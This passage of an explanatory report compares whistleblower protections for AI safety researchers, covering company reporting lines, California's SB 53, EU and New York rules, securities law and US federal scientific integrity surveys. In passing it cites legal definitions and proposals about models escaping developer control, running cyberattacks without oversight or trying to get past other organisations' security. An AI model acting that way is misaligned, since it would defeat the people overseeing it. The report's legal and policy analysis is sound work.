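| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with just over half the votes held by Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Alphabet's leadership; no safety body with clear power to halt a release | No executive risk officer identified | The whistleblowing function, by Google's account |
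| Meta | Shareholders, with about three-fifths of the votes held by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive | Nobody named; the safety framework gives the board no stated power over releases | Director of Alignment and Risk | The whistleblowing function, by Meta's account |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner, which Elon Musk runs | Nobody named | None identified | The whistleblowing function, by xAI's account of November 2025 |
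| Alibaba Cloud | Its parent, Alibaba Group | Nobody named | Safety work shared by the Qwen team and the group's security team | Not disclosed; reports go to a compliance officer |

The missing reporting lines matter to a researcher with an unwelcome finding. If the head of safety reports to the executive responsible for launches, that executive can settle a dispute before the board hears of it. A head of safety who reports directly to a board committee can raise the dispute there without going through that executive. The companies could publish their reporting lines without revealing anything about their technology.

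Five of the six companies said that their whistleblowing function could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. This power is useful, but the investigators still work for the company, and the policies include little about what happens if the investigators make a mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta scored zero for a right to appeal to an independent body, and Google scored 5.

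xAI's history shows that owners can remove a public purpose as well as adopt one. The company registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary business and became a benefit corporation, with a stated duty to society and the environment, a month later. It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing it. Its lawyers continued to describe it in court as a benefit corporation for up to a year afterwards, in a case against OpenAI. The purpose had no separate body like Anthropic's trust to defend it.

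### Does ownership make a difference?

The policy scores don't show that a foundation or trust leads to better written protections. Google scored about as well as OpenAI, which has a foundation, and Anthropic, which has a trust. Google and Meta are both controlled by their founders, but their scores were 2.7 points apart in November 2025. Most of that gap closed when Meta answered the questionnaire.

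This is a weak test, however, because a company can easily copy good wording. Campaigners give all the companies similar advice, and new laws require large developers to maintain internal channels. Ownership is more likely to matter when following the policy would delay an expensive model. A board without a financial stake might then be more willing to back the researcher than one answerable to investors. The policy scores don't cover such decisions.

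The institute's broader grades for governance and accountability seem to favour the unusual structures, but they can't show that such a structure leads to better treatment of researchers. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Company structure is one of the four things the panel assessed, so a company with a trust or foundation can get a better grade for having one.

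Although public incidents seem to offer more direct evidence, since they concern what companies did, a simple count of them penalises companies where staff can dissent openly. The public sees only the cases that someone was willing and able to disclose. Suppose two companies each bury ten safety findings in a year, each finding by a different researcher. At the first, staff feel free to criticise management, and five of the ten researchers go public. At the second, a lifetime non-disparagement clause frightens all but one into silence. Newspapers would report five scandals at the first and one at the second, although the two companies had behaved equally badly.

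The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A company that handles concerns well gives its staff less reason to contact a journalist, and the institute counts a low number of leaks as a sign of a healthy culture. But a company can also have few leaks because its staff are afraid. The institute's reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have no publicly reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation. Some gave weight to the clean record, while others thought there was not much to evaluate.

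AIWI's collection of 22 whistleblower cases has a similar limitation. Sixteen are anonymous accounts from March 2025 to February 2026, which come from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI but not Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's researchers may have had fewer complaints, been more afraid to speak up, or not known anyone who would publish their accounts.

Company size also distorts the comparison. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, in many more kinds of work, so more disputes can arise there. The institute's record for Google includes a sales employee who complained about a manager's sexual boasting and later lost a whistleblowing claim at a London tribunal. Adding that case to a count of suppressed safety findings would do little to help readers judge how DeepMind treats its researchers.

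A fair test would follow safety findings from the moment someone notices a problem. An outside body would anonymously survey safety researchers at every company, using the same questions: whether they had seen a serious problem in the past year, whom they told and what happened next. The answers would provide a reporting rate for each company. Publication review records could show how long papers waited and whether reviewers changed the papers' conclusions. Personnel records could show whether people who raised concerns later lost pay, promotions or jobs more often than similar colleagues who didn't.

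For evidence from other industries, AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Well-run companies may encourage more reporting, so the study doesn't prove that reports prevented lawsuits or fines. It is still a good reason not to treat a high number of reports as a sign of misconduct.

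Even with complete data, half a dozen AI companies would be a very small sample. They differ in size, age, leadership and the people they attract. If Anthropic had the highest reporting rate, the trust might be the cause, or it might be that employees joined because they were worried about AI.

Comparing each company before and after a change of ownership would remove some of these differences. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, SpaceX bought xAI four months later, and Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Surveys before and after each event could have shown whether staff became more reluctant to report. AIWI's survey may have reached some Anthropic employees before the listing, but respondents could leave out their employer's name, so those employees' answers may be impossible to identify.

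## Whistleblower laws that cover AI developers

Whistleblower laws still apply if an AI company rewrites its own reporting policy, which it can do at any time. The main American statute for AI researchers is California's SB 53, which has protected some employees of the most advanced developers since January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

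SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates' revenue, have extra duties. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so an employee may not know whether the law applies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, treated Google and Anthropic as subject to such rules too. All four have probably passed both thresholds by now.

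### Which employees, dangers and recipients count

All employees are protected when they report that the company broke the law, but only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model in a way that injures or kills someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes harm.

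A researcher who tests models for weapons risks clearly qualifies for protection under SB 53. An engineer who guards the company's servers might, because a thief could steal model weights from those servers. A researcher who studies emotional dependence on chatbots probably doesn't. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to decide who is covered. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the state could make up for some of the law's weaknesses through its interpretation of the law.

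A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
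- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some serious dangers. If criminals directed a model to attack hospital computers, the risk would not count, no matter how many patients died, because people would be directing the attack. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which matters to researchers who worry about military use.

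Under SB 53, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is specific and substantial. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to meet the law's conditions. She has a point about the numbers, since nobody can calculate whether a new kind of failure would kill 40 people or 60. But the law does protect warnings about a danger before any harm occurs, although the newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws lists it as giving no such protection.

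Reporting a breach of the law is often easier than reporting a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, already protected any employee who reported a breach, and SB 53 gave AI developers new legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who sees the company skip a test promised in its framework can therefore report the omission without estimating how many people might die.

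A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They don't have to tell the company first. The law does not define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also criticises the missing definition. AI companies often hire contractors to test for safety problems, but contractors have no protection unless a court decides that they are really employees.

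### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. These rules improve on OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for handling a safety concern and lets the Compliance team decide whether to escalate it.

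An employee can use the channel with only a good-faith belief that a danger exists, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause for that belief. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim if the company retaliates. The law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who made a report, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often do so, because so few people qualify to use the channel.

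The institute also criticises the lack of confidentiality for reports to the Attorney General, but existing law provides some. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a state hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use. During the initial review of a call, officials must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential.

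If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment, even as one reason among several. The company must then prove, to a stricter standard, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps the employee because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. To get a temporary order against the retaliation, the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

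Lawyers disagree about whether SB 53 allows damages. The law mentions legal fees but not damages, and Luskin reads it as providing no compensatory or punitive damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says it does allow damages, and the Institute for Law & AI agrees. Their reading seems better, since the law expressly preserves remedies under other state laws. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, but a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under eleven minutes, so a lawsuit is the only serious deterrent.

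### One danger reported to four people

Suppose a researcher at a large developer in California finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a deadly virus, but managers still plan to release it next week. The researcher's job is to assess such risks, so they are a covered employee under SB 53. An outbreak could kill far more than 50 people, and the test results give the researcher reasonable cause for concern. The law excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere, but this model provides more than that. Whether SB 53 protects the researcher then depends on whom they tell.

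| Recipient | Does SB 53 protect the report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's manager | Yes | The manager has authority over the researcher |
| The state Attorney General | Yes | The law names the Attorney General as a recipient |
| An outside evaluator, such as METR | No | Evaluators are not on the list, even if they work in the company's offices |
| A journalist | No | The law has no exception for public disclosure, however urgent the danger |

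SB 53 leaves the company free to punish the researcher under its confidentiality rules for talking to the evaluator or the journalist, unless another law or the company's own promises prevent that. SB 53 doesn't itself forbid those conversations. Anthropic's permission for staff to talk to METR would help, but Anthropic could withdraw it. British and EU law can protect a disclosure to the press in grave cases.

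Even a protected report may not stop the release. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and SB 53 gives the state's emergency office no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

If a product engineer made the discovery instead, the danger alone would not be enough for protection. The engineer would need evidence of a breach, such as the company breaking a promise in its framework to withhold any model with this ability. Any employee could report such a breach to their manager or the Attorney General, though the engineer might have to wait until the company had released the model.

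The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach would also have had difficulty meeting the definition of catastrophic risk. They told people with authority over them, but nothing published about the breach suggests it came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They would have had a better argument if the poor monitoring also broke OpenAI's framework. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security. The proposals Engadget describes did not include wider whistleblower protection.

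### What would decide the October 2026 dismissals

If Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni or Jasmine Wang sued OpenAI under SB 53, a court would first need to know what each had reported and to whom. All three worked on safety, so they could plausibly argue that they were covered employees. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He believes OpenAI fired him for this. If he warned his managers, he reported to eligible recipients, but he would still have to show that he had described a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. A general worry about the direction of the industry might not qualify.

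The court would then look at whether these reports contributed to the dismissals. It would consider who made the decision, whether they knew about the reports, and what they wrote to each other beforehand. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. If that was the only reason, SB 53 might not help him, because METR is not an eligible recipient. He could have a stronger claim if OpenAI had fired him for complaining to his manager.

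If the reports did contribute, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway. It could support that with records of its leak inquiry, or with evidence that it had fired people for the same conduct when they had never raised a safety concern. The researchers could respond by citing OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in which the company promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and noted that many of its researchers already work with outside safety organisations. A court could ask whether any of those colleagues had also used Signal or disappearing messages and kept their jobs. In Wang's case, the court would have to establish what she did wrong in an email account that OpenAI had given her access to, and whether she had made a protected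 report.

Retaliation cases are hard to win even when the timing looks suspicious. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody could prove this was retaliation. SB 53's burden of proof would make retaliation easier to prove, but only after the employee had linked the dismissal to a protected report.

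No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 had come to light by early December 2026. The Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times, and does not appear to concern the treatment of whistleblowers. The Attorney General's annual reports, required from January 2027, will summarise only the employee reports that the office has reviewed. Concerns that employees raise only inside their companies will reach the directors but not the public.

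### New York, Congress and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. For whistleblowers, New York relies on its general employment law, which protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law also covers contractors, and a serious danger to one person can be enough. An AI researcher may therefore have better protection under New York's general law than under SB 53, California's AI-specific law.

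A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend similar protection across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. In late September 2026 Grassley sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

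Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes another proposal, a draft House bill that includes whistleblower protections but would override state laws on model development for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so whether Californian employees kept their current rights would depend on the bill's final wording.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, enforceable protection from retaliation for such reports begins in August 2026 for people with employment contracts under EU law. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the postponement reported in The National Law Review concerns high-risk AI systems, a separate category from the general-purpose models these companies build. Google DeepMind's researchers in London have British contracts, so they generally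 must rely on British law.

The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined to sign the code. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to think it is true. The promise applies even if the information doesn't concern a breach of the law. The European AI Office accepts reports through an online tool. An American employee could use it, but would not gain European employment rights by doing so.

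### What securities law adds

Employees of listed companies have another option when their company misleads investors about a safety problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects those who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans retaliation against people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays successful whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties.

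American staff at Google and Meta have long had these protections, and Anthropic's staff gained those for listed companies when it went public in November 2026. If Anthropic told investors that none of its models had a certain dangerous ability, a researcher whose tests showed otherwise might have evidence of securities fraud. But if the company described the danger honestly and released the model anyway, it would not have deceived investors, so securities law would do little to protect a researcher who objected.

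Some Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules also apply to private companies. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs* describes how employees relied on these rules in 2024, when OpenAI was not publicly traded. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up whistleblower rewards.

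### No ban on shelving a study

All of these laws protect people who report problems, but none directly forbids a company from shelving a study. SB 53 comes closest by requiring large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, including the results, when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

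A company that completed one of these assessments and hid an alarming result could be breaking the law, and any employee could report it. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check what the company removed.

These publication duties do not help a researcher whose manager cancels a study before it produces results. They also do not cover a blocked paper on a subject outside the company's framework, which the company writes itself. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation.

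The EU code addresses interference more directly. Signatories commit to letting staff challenge decisions about risk, keeping risk management staff independent, and giving them incentives to estimate risks correctly. A company that made its risk team lower an estimate to suit a launch date would have trouble showing that it had kept these commitments. However, the code relies on the European Commission for enforcement and does not give researchers a right to publish.

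### The case for keeping the protections narrow

AI companies have good reasons to fear a broad whistleblower law. An employee may have to describe a training method to explain why a model is dangerous. That method can be worth billions of dollars, and a company can't make it secret again once a rival has learned it. Some reports could also help a foreign government steal a model or a terrorist make a weapon.

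A broad law could also be hard to manage. If thousands of employees could claim protection for any safety worry, an employee who expected to lose their job could file a report first. The company would then have to meet a demanding standard of proof to justify the dismissal, which might make it reluctant to dismiss people who had leaked secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider such harms. Gandhi accepted that if too many people had protection, more might use it unfairly.

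The bill was much broader in July 2025, when it protected all employees and barred contracts that would stop outside risk assessors from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities. The legislature removed both provisions before passing it. In a later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed several other cuts, including the loss of independent audits, to opponents' concerns. Wiener later said he could not remember the reasons for the final changes, and his office declined to name the people involved.

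The final law addresses the concern about secrecy mainly by restricting who can receive a report. Employee reports are exempt from California's public records law. Before sharing a report with the legislature or another agency, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The annual public summary must leave out anything that would compromise any of these three.

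These safeguards would work just as well for product engineers and contractors, whose reports would go to the same officials. Only the manageability argument supports excluding them, and experience in other industries weakens it. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, and those industries have trade secrets too. Dropping the clause on outside assessors is even harder to justify, because assessors already have the confidential information and the clause would have let them take it only to the authorities or back to the developer.

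### What 30 whistleblowers can show about the design of a law

Beri and Baker's study of 30 whistleblowers offers some evidence on whether money, anonymity and protection from retaliation encourage people to report. Beri and Baker chose the cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and recorded 58 details about each. Where possible, they relied on interviews with the whistleblowers and reports in major newspapers.

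Money seems to have motivated 27% of the whistleblowers, while at least 87% had a moral motive. But only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so we can't tell from these figures how many more people would report if rewards were common. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards increase reporting, although the evidence conflicts on whether rewards weaken moral motives.

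They recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalty than the 10–30% available in finance, because AI whistleblowers may be giving up very lucrative careers. SB 53 offers no reward. A 30% share of its largest penalty for a single violation would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

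Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it. Beri and Baker don't conclude that anonymity is unimportant, because people who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on lists of famous whistleblowers. They recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports, either through a lawyer or online.

Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of the cases, social pressure in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. The true figures could be much higher, because many of the sources did not discuss these deterrents. A ban on retaliation addresses only the first. SB 53's monthly updates might reduce the doubt that anyone will act, if employees believe them.

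All 30 people spoke up, however, so the figures can't show what keeps others silent. If 90% of those who stay silent fear retaliation, compared with 43% of those who speak, fear is probably a major reason for silence, but if the figure is 43% in both groups, fear does little to explain who speaks. To compensate, Beri and Baker also looked at colleagues who had known about the wrongdoing and said nothing, but they found too little reliable information about them to publish.

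## US federal science agencies and their surveys of scientists

Many US federal agencies have had written rules against suppressing research for more than a decade, while the whistleblower laws that cover AI developers contain no direct ban on it. Government scientists can face pressures similar to those on AI safety researchers. A finding that a pesticide causes cancer, or that a fish stock is collapsing, can anger an industry or embarrass the president who appointed the agency's head. The motives are more often political than commercial, but managers can delay a report, soften its wording or move funding elsewhere, just as they can at an AI company.

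Outsiders can also ask government scientists what happens to their work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that campaigns against political interference in research, has surveyed them ten times since 2005, most recently in 2022. Goldman and colleagues analysed the 2018 survey.

### What an integrity policy contains

Policies differ between agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, set detailed rules for itself in its *Scientific Integrity Policy* (2023). Officials could not suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes. Press officers could not ask scientists to present a result less accurately, and reviewers could not hold back data "without scientific justification". Under such a rule, Google's lawyers would have needed a scientific reason to remove a finding from Nicholas Carlini's paper on language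 models.

If a public document relied on a scientist's research, the scientist could review its scientific content in draft and object to it, but had no veto. The policy also prohibited cutting research resources without a scientific justification, so it covered managers who cut a project's funding instead of censoring it. None of the published AI company policies has a similar rule for computing power.

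A scientific integrity official handled complaints. The official had to have scientific credentials and be a career employee, whose job does not end when a president leaves. Anyone the policy covered could complain, even if they had not witnessed the violation. The official assessed each complaint, and the process had to include fact-finding, a decision on remedies and an appeal. The policy banned retaliation and applied to political appointees as well as permanent staff.

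The policy's main weakness was that the official reported to the office's director, who had also appointed them. If the director suppressed a report, its author would have had to rely on the director's own subordinate. In a disagreement, the official could seek help from a government-wide committee on scientific integrity, but the policy created no right that anyone could enforce in court.

### How the policies spread

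Before 2011, most government science agencies had no such policy, according to Goldman and colleagues. The campaign for these policies grew under George W. Bush, when the Union of Concerned Scientists counted nearly 100 incidents in which the administration sidelined scientists or their work, and thousands of scientists signed a protest statement. In memoranda in 2009 and 2010, the Obama administration told agencies to act, and many then adopted their first policies.

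The policies survived Donald Trump's first term, and Joe Biden set out to strengthen them. A week after taking office, Biden (2021) declared in *Memorandum on Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking* that political considerations should never distort scientific findings. The memorandum set up a task force to review the existing policies and required every agency to appoint an integrity official. The task force reported in January 2022. A year later the White House published a framework for new policies, which agencies wrote until the last days of Biden's presidency.

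Many agencies were slow to adopt even the basics. In *Protecting Government Science from Political Interference* (2024), the nonprofit Union of Concerned Scientists checked 38 agencies for a recently updated policy, a named official with contact details, and annual reports on investigations. It rated 27 "poor" or "worst" and only five "good" or "best".

### Who answered the surveys

In February and March 2018, Iowa State University emailed the survey to 63,248 addresses at 16 agencies. The survey had 52 core questions, mostly statements that scientists could agree or disagree with. The university received 4,211 responses, a rate of 6.67%, with rates at individual agencies ranging from about 2% to 19%. It removed anything from the responses that could identify the respondents.

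The next survey went to 46,616 people at six agencies in September and October 2022. Only 1,828 (3.92%) replied, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track*. Earlier surveys had much higher response rates. The group's *Surveys of Scientists at Federal Agencies* records that nearly 30% of Fish and Wildlife Service scientists replied in 2005, although the agency had told them not to, and that almost 1,600 of nearly 5,500 scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replied in 2007.

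Goldman and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline by 2018. Officials had told some staff at the EPA, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) not to take part. Some people may have feared retaliation for answering, mistaken the email for a scam or been tired of surveys. The mailing lists were also worse. The EPA's came from a February 2017 copy of its staff directory that left out job titles, so many recipients may not have been scientists.

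Goldman and colleagues warn that the results do not represent federal scientists in general. In 2022, 456 people, about a quarter of respondents but only 1% of those invited, reported that someone had asked or told them to omit politically contentious words from their work. The true share among those invited could be anywhere from 1% to 97%, depending on how the nonrespondents would have answered. The direction of the bias is unclear, because people with a grievance may be more likely to respond, while the most frightened may delete the email.

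Comparisons between agencies or years are more reliable than any single percentage if similar kinds of people respond each time, but nobody can check whether they did.

### Five groups of scientists with policies, in 2018

By 2018 the EPA, NOAA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of the Interior all had comprehensive integrity policies, supported by officers, training and committees, but their scientists described very different workplaces. The figures for Interior combine the Fish and Wildlife Service, the National Park Service and the US Geological Survey.

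| Share of respondents in 2018 who said that | EPA | Interior | CDC | NOAA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention to political interests hindered science-based decisions | 83% | 58% | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| political appointees were among the greatest barriers to such decisions | 60% | 40% | 21% | 17% | 10% |
| their direct supervisor stood behind scientists on contentious subjects | 65% | 74% | 64% | 67% | 66% |
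| their agency followed its integrity policy | 46% | 76% | 87% | 79% | 80% |

The third row shows that EPA scientists were about as likely as FDA scientists to trust their immediate boss, so the difference between the two agencies seems to have come from higher up. Written comments fit this explanation. Many FDA respondents praised their commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and one was pleasantly surprised by his interest in the science. An EPA respondent accused the agency's top leaders of appointing "political hacks" who did not understand the scientific process. The CDC had no politically appointed head at the time, and its scientists were generally positive about the career staff running it.

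The subject matter may also have contributed, since the new administration had more reason to object to the EPA's work on pollution and climate than to most drug reviews. That effect would still come from politics rather than from the written rules.

Most respondents at Interior said that their agency followed its policy, but most also said that political interests got in the way of science. Goldman and colleagues offer two explanations. Scientists may have been thinking of their own colleagues when they answered the question about the policy. Political appointees may also have been doing things the policies did not cover, because the policies focused on the rights and duties of career staff.

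Some scientists censored themselves without any order that a policy could have forbidden. At the EPA, 31% of respondents said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, although nobody had explicitly told them to. The figure was 26% at Interior and 16% at NOAA. An integrity official enforcing a ban on altering research has little to investigate in such cases.

### Fear of retaliation

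Goldman and colleagues also compared scientists' responses in different years on whether they could voice concerns about their agency's work without fearing retaliation. The share who disagreed that they could do so rose from 29% in 2015 to 36% in 2018 at the Fish and Wildlife Service, and fell from 36% in 2006 to 22% in 2018 at the FDA.

The EPA had the largest change, from 24% to 44%. The paper dates the earlier figure to 2015, but the Union of Concerned Scientists lists no EPA survey in that year. The 24% represents 382 people, which implies about 1,590 respondents, matching the number who answered the 2007 EPA survey. The earlier figure almost certainly comes from that survey, five years before the EPA adopted its integrity policy in 2012. EPA scientists therefore reported more fear of speaking six years after the policy was adopted than before it existed.

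Far fewer invitees replied in 2018, so part of the increase could reflect who chose to answer. The FDA's figures moved in the opposite direction over a similar period. The two agencies' results provide no evidence that adopting a policy reliably reduces fear.

### More training, but similar reports of censorship

If the policies work, censorship ought to decline as more scientists learn what the rules say. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which protects endangered species, is a good place to check because its training improved so much. In 2015, 32% of respondents there said they had received adequate training on the integrity policy. The share rose to 56% in 2018 and 72% in 2022. (The published chart gives 535 respondents for 2018, which is probably a mistake, since the 189 people who agreed would be 56% of only about 340.)

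The share of the service's scientists who said someone had asked or told them to omit contentious words barely changed, from 29% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. With roughly 350 answers in the first year and 215 in the second, a gap of four points could easily be chance even in a properly random sample. The other agencies had no common trend either:

| Agency | Asked or told to omit contentious words, 2018 | The same, 2022 |
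|---|---|---|
| CDC | 30% | 36% |
| EPA | 37% | 31% |
| FDA | 14% | 25% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 29% | 25% |
| NOAA | 16% | 21% |
| US Department of Agriculture | 23% | 15% |

The share fell at three agencies and rose at three, and the biggest change was an increase at the FDA. The pandemic may explain some of the increases, because it made health research more contentious. One CDC scientist complained in 2022 that the White House was stopping the agency from briefing the press when it changed its scientific recommendations. Over a quarter of CDC respondents said political pressure had inappropriately influenced COVID-19 policy about half the time or more since January 2021.

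The question itself could also hide an improvement, because its published wording sets no time limit. A scientist whose manager struck out "climate change" in 2018 could truthfully agree again in 2022. Training might also push the number up by teaching people that an edit they used to accept is a violation. The flat figures therefore don't prove that the policies failed, but they provide no evidence that the policies reduced censorship. Answers to a related question don't provide any either, since similar shares of scientists in both years said that someone had asked or told them to avoid contentious topics altogether.

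### Rules or leaders?

The Union of Concerned Scientists concluded that its 2022 survey showed "the powerful, positive effects of strengthening scientific integrity policies" under Biden. Across the six agencies, 79% of respondents said their agency followed its policy, and 63% of those who knew about the administration's reforms expected the reforms to protect scientists better.

At the EPA, 63% of respondents said they could express concerns without fear of retaliation, so at most 37% felt they could not, down from 44% in 2018. The share who thought their office had recently become more effective rose from 5% to 51%.

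The new policies came too late to explain the better answers in 2022. The survey closed on 28 October 2022, eleven weeks before the White House published the framework for those policies, and the EPA did not replace its 2012 policy until January 2025. EPA scientists gave some of the worst answers in 2018 and much better ones in 2022, under the same written rules but different leadership. One NOAA scientist reported a more supportive tone from the administration but no "concrete action or results".

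The Fish and Wildlife Service provides a second reason to doubt that knowing the rules makes people feel safe. Between 2015 and 2018, the share of its scientists with adequate training rose by 24 percentage points, but the share who feared retaliation also rose.

Goldman and colleagues are more cautious than the later report. They found that having a policy and staff to run it did not, on its own, predict what scientists thought of their agency. Competent and trustworthy leaders seemed to matter, as did scientists' sense that the agency valued their work. Goldman and colleagues still recommend comprehensive policies, partly because the 2018 policies may have been too narrow or poorly applied.

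The Union of Concerned Scientists has a stake in these results. It has campaigned for integrity policies for decades, it used its report on the 2022 survey to ask Congress for a law on the subject, and it says its surveys have "helped bolster the case for reform". Scientists who know and like the organisation may be more likely to answer its emails. These are reasons to trust the numbers more than the headline, but they don't make the numbers wrong. The organisation also published the censorship table, which doesn't help its argument.

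The evidence fits the leadership explanation better. It can't rule out some benefit from the rules, because the president who strengthened them also appointed leaders who were friendlier to the agencies' scientists. A policy could also help one scientist get a paper released without affecting the average answer to a survey. Complaint records such as the EPA's are more likely to show that kind of effect. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to survey an agency with a strong policy and leaders who disliked it.

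### The order of May 2025

In 2022 a Fish and Wildlife Service scientist described "a constant fear that it can all be demolished again" under a new administration. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and signed an executive order on scientific standards on 23 May. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* presents the order as a defence against politicised research, accusing the CDC under Biden of letting a teachers' union edit its guidance on reopening schools. The order calls for science that is reproducible, transparent and open about uncertainty, which few scientists would oppose.

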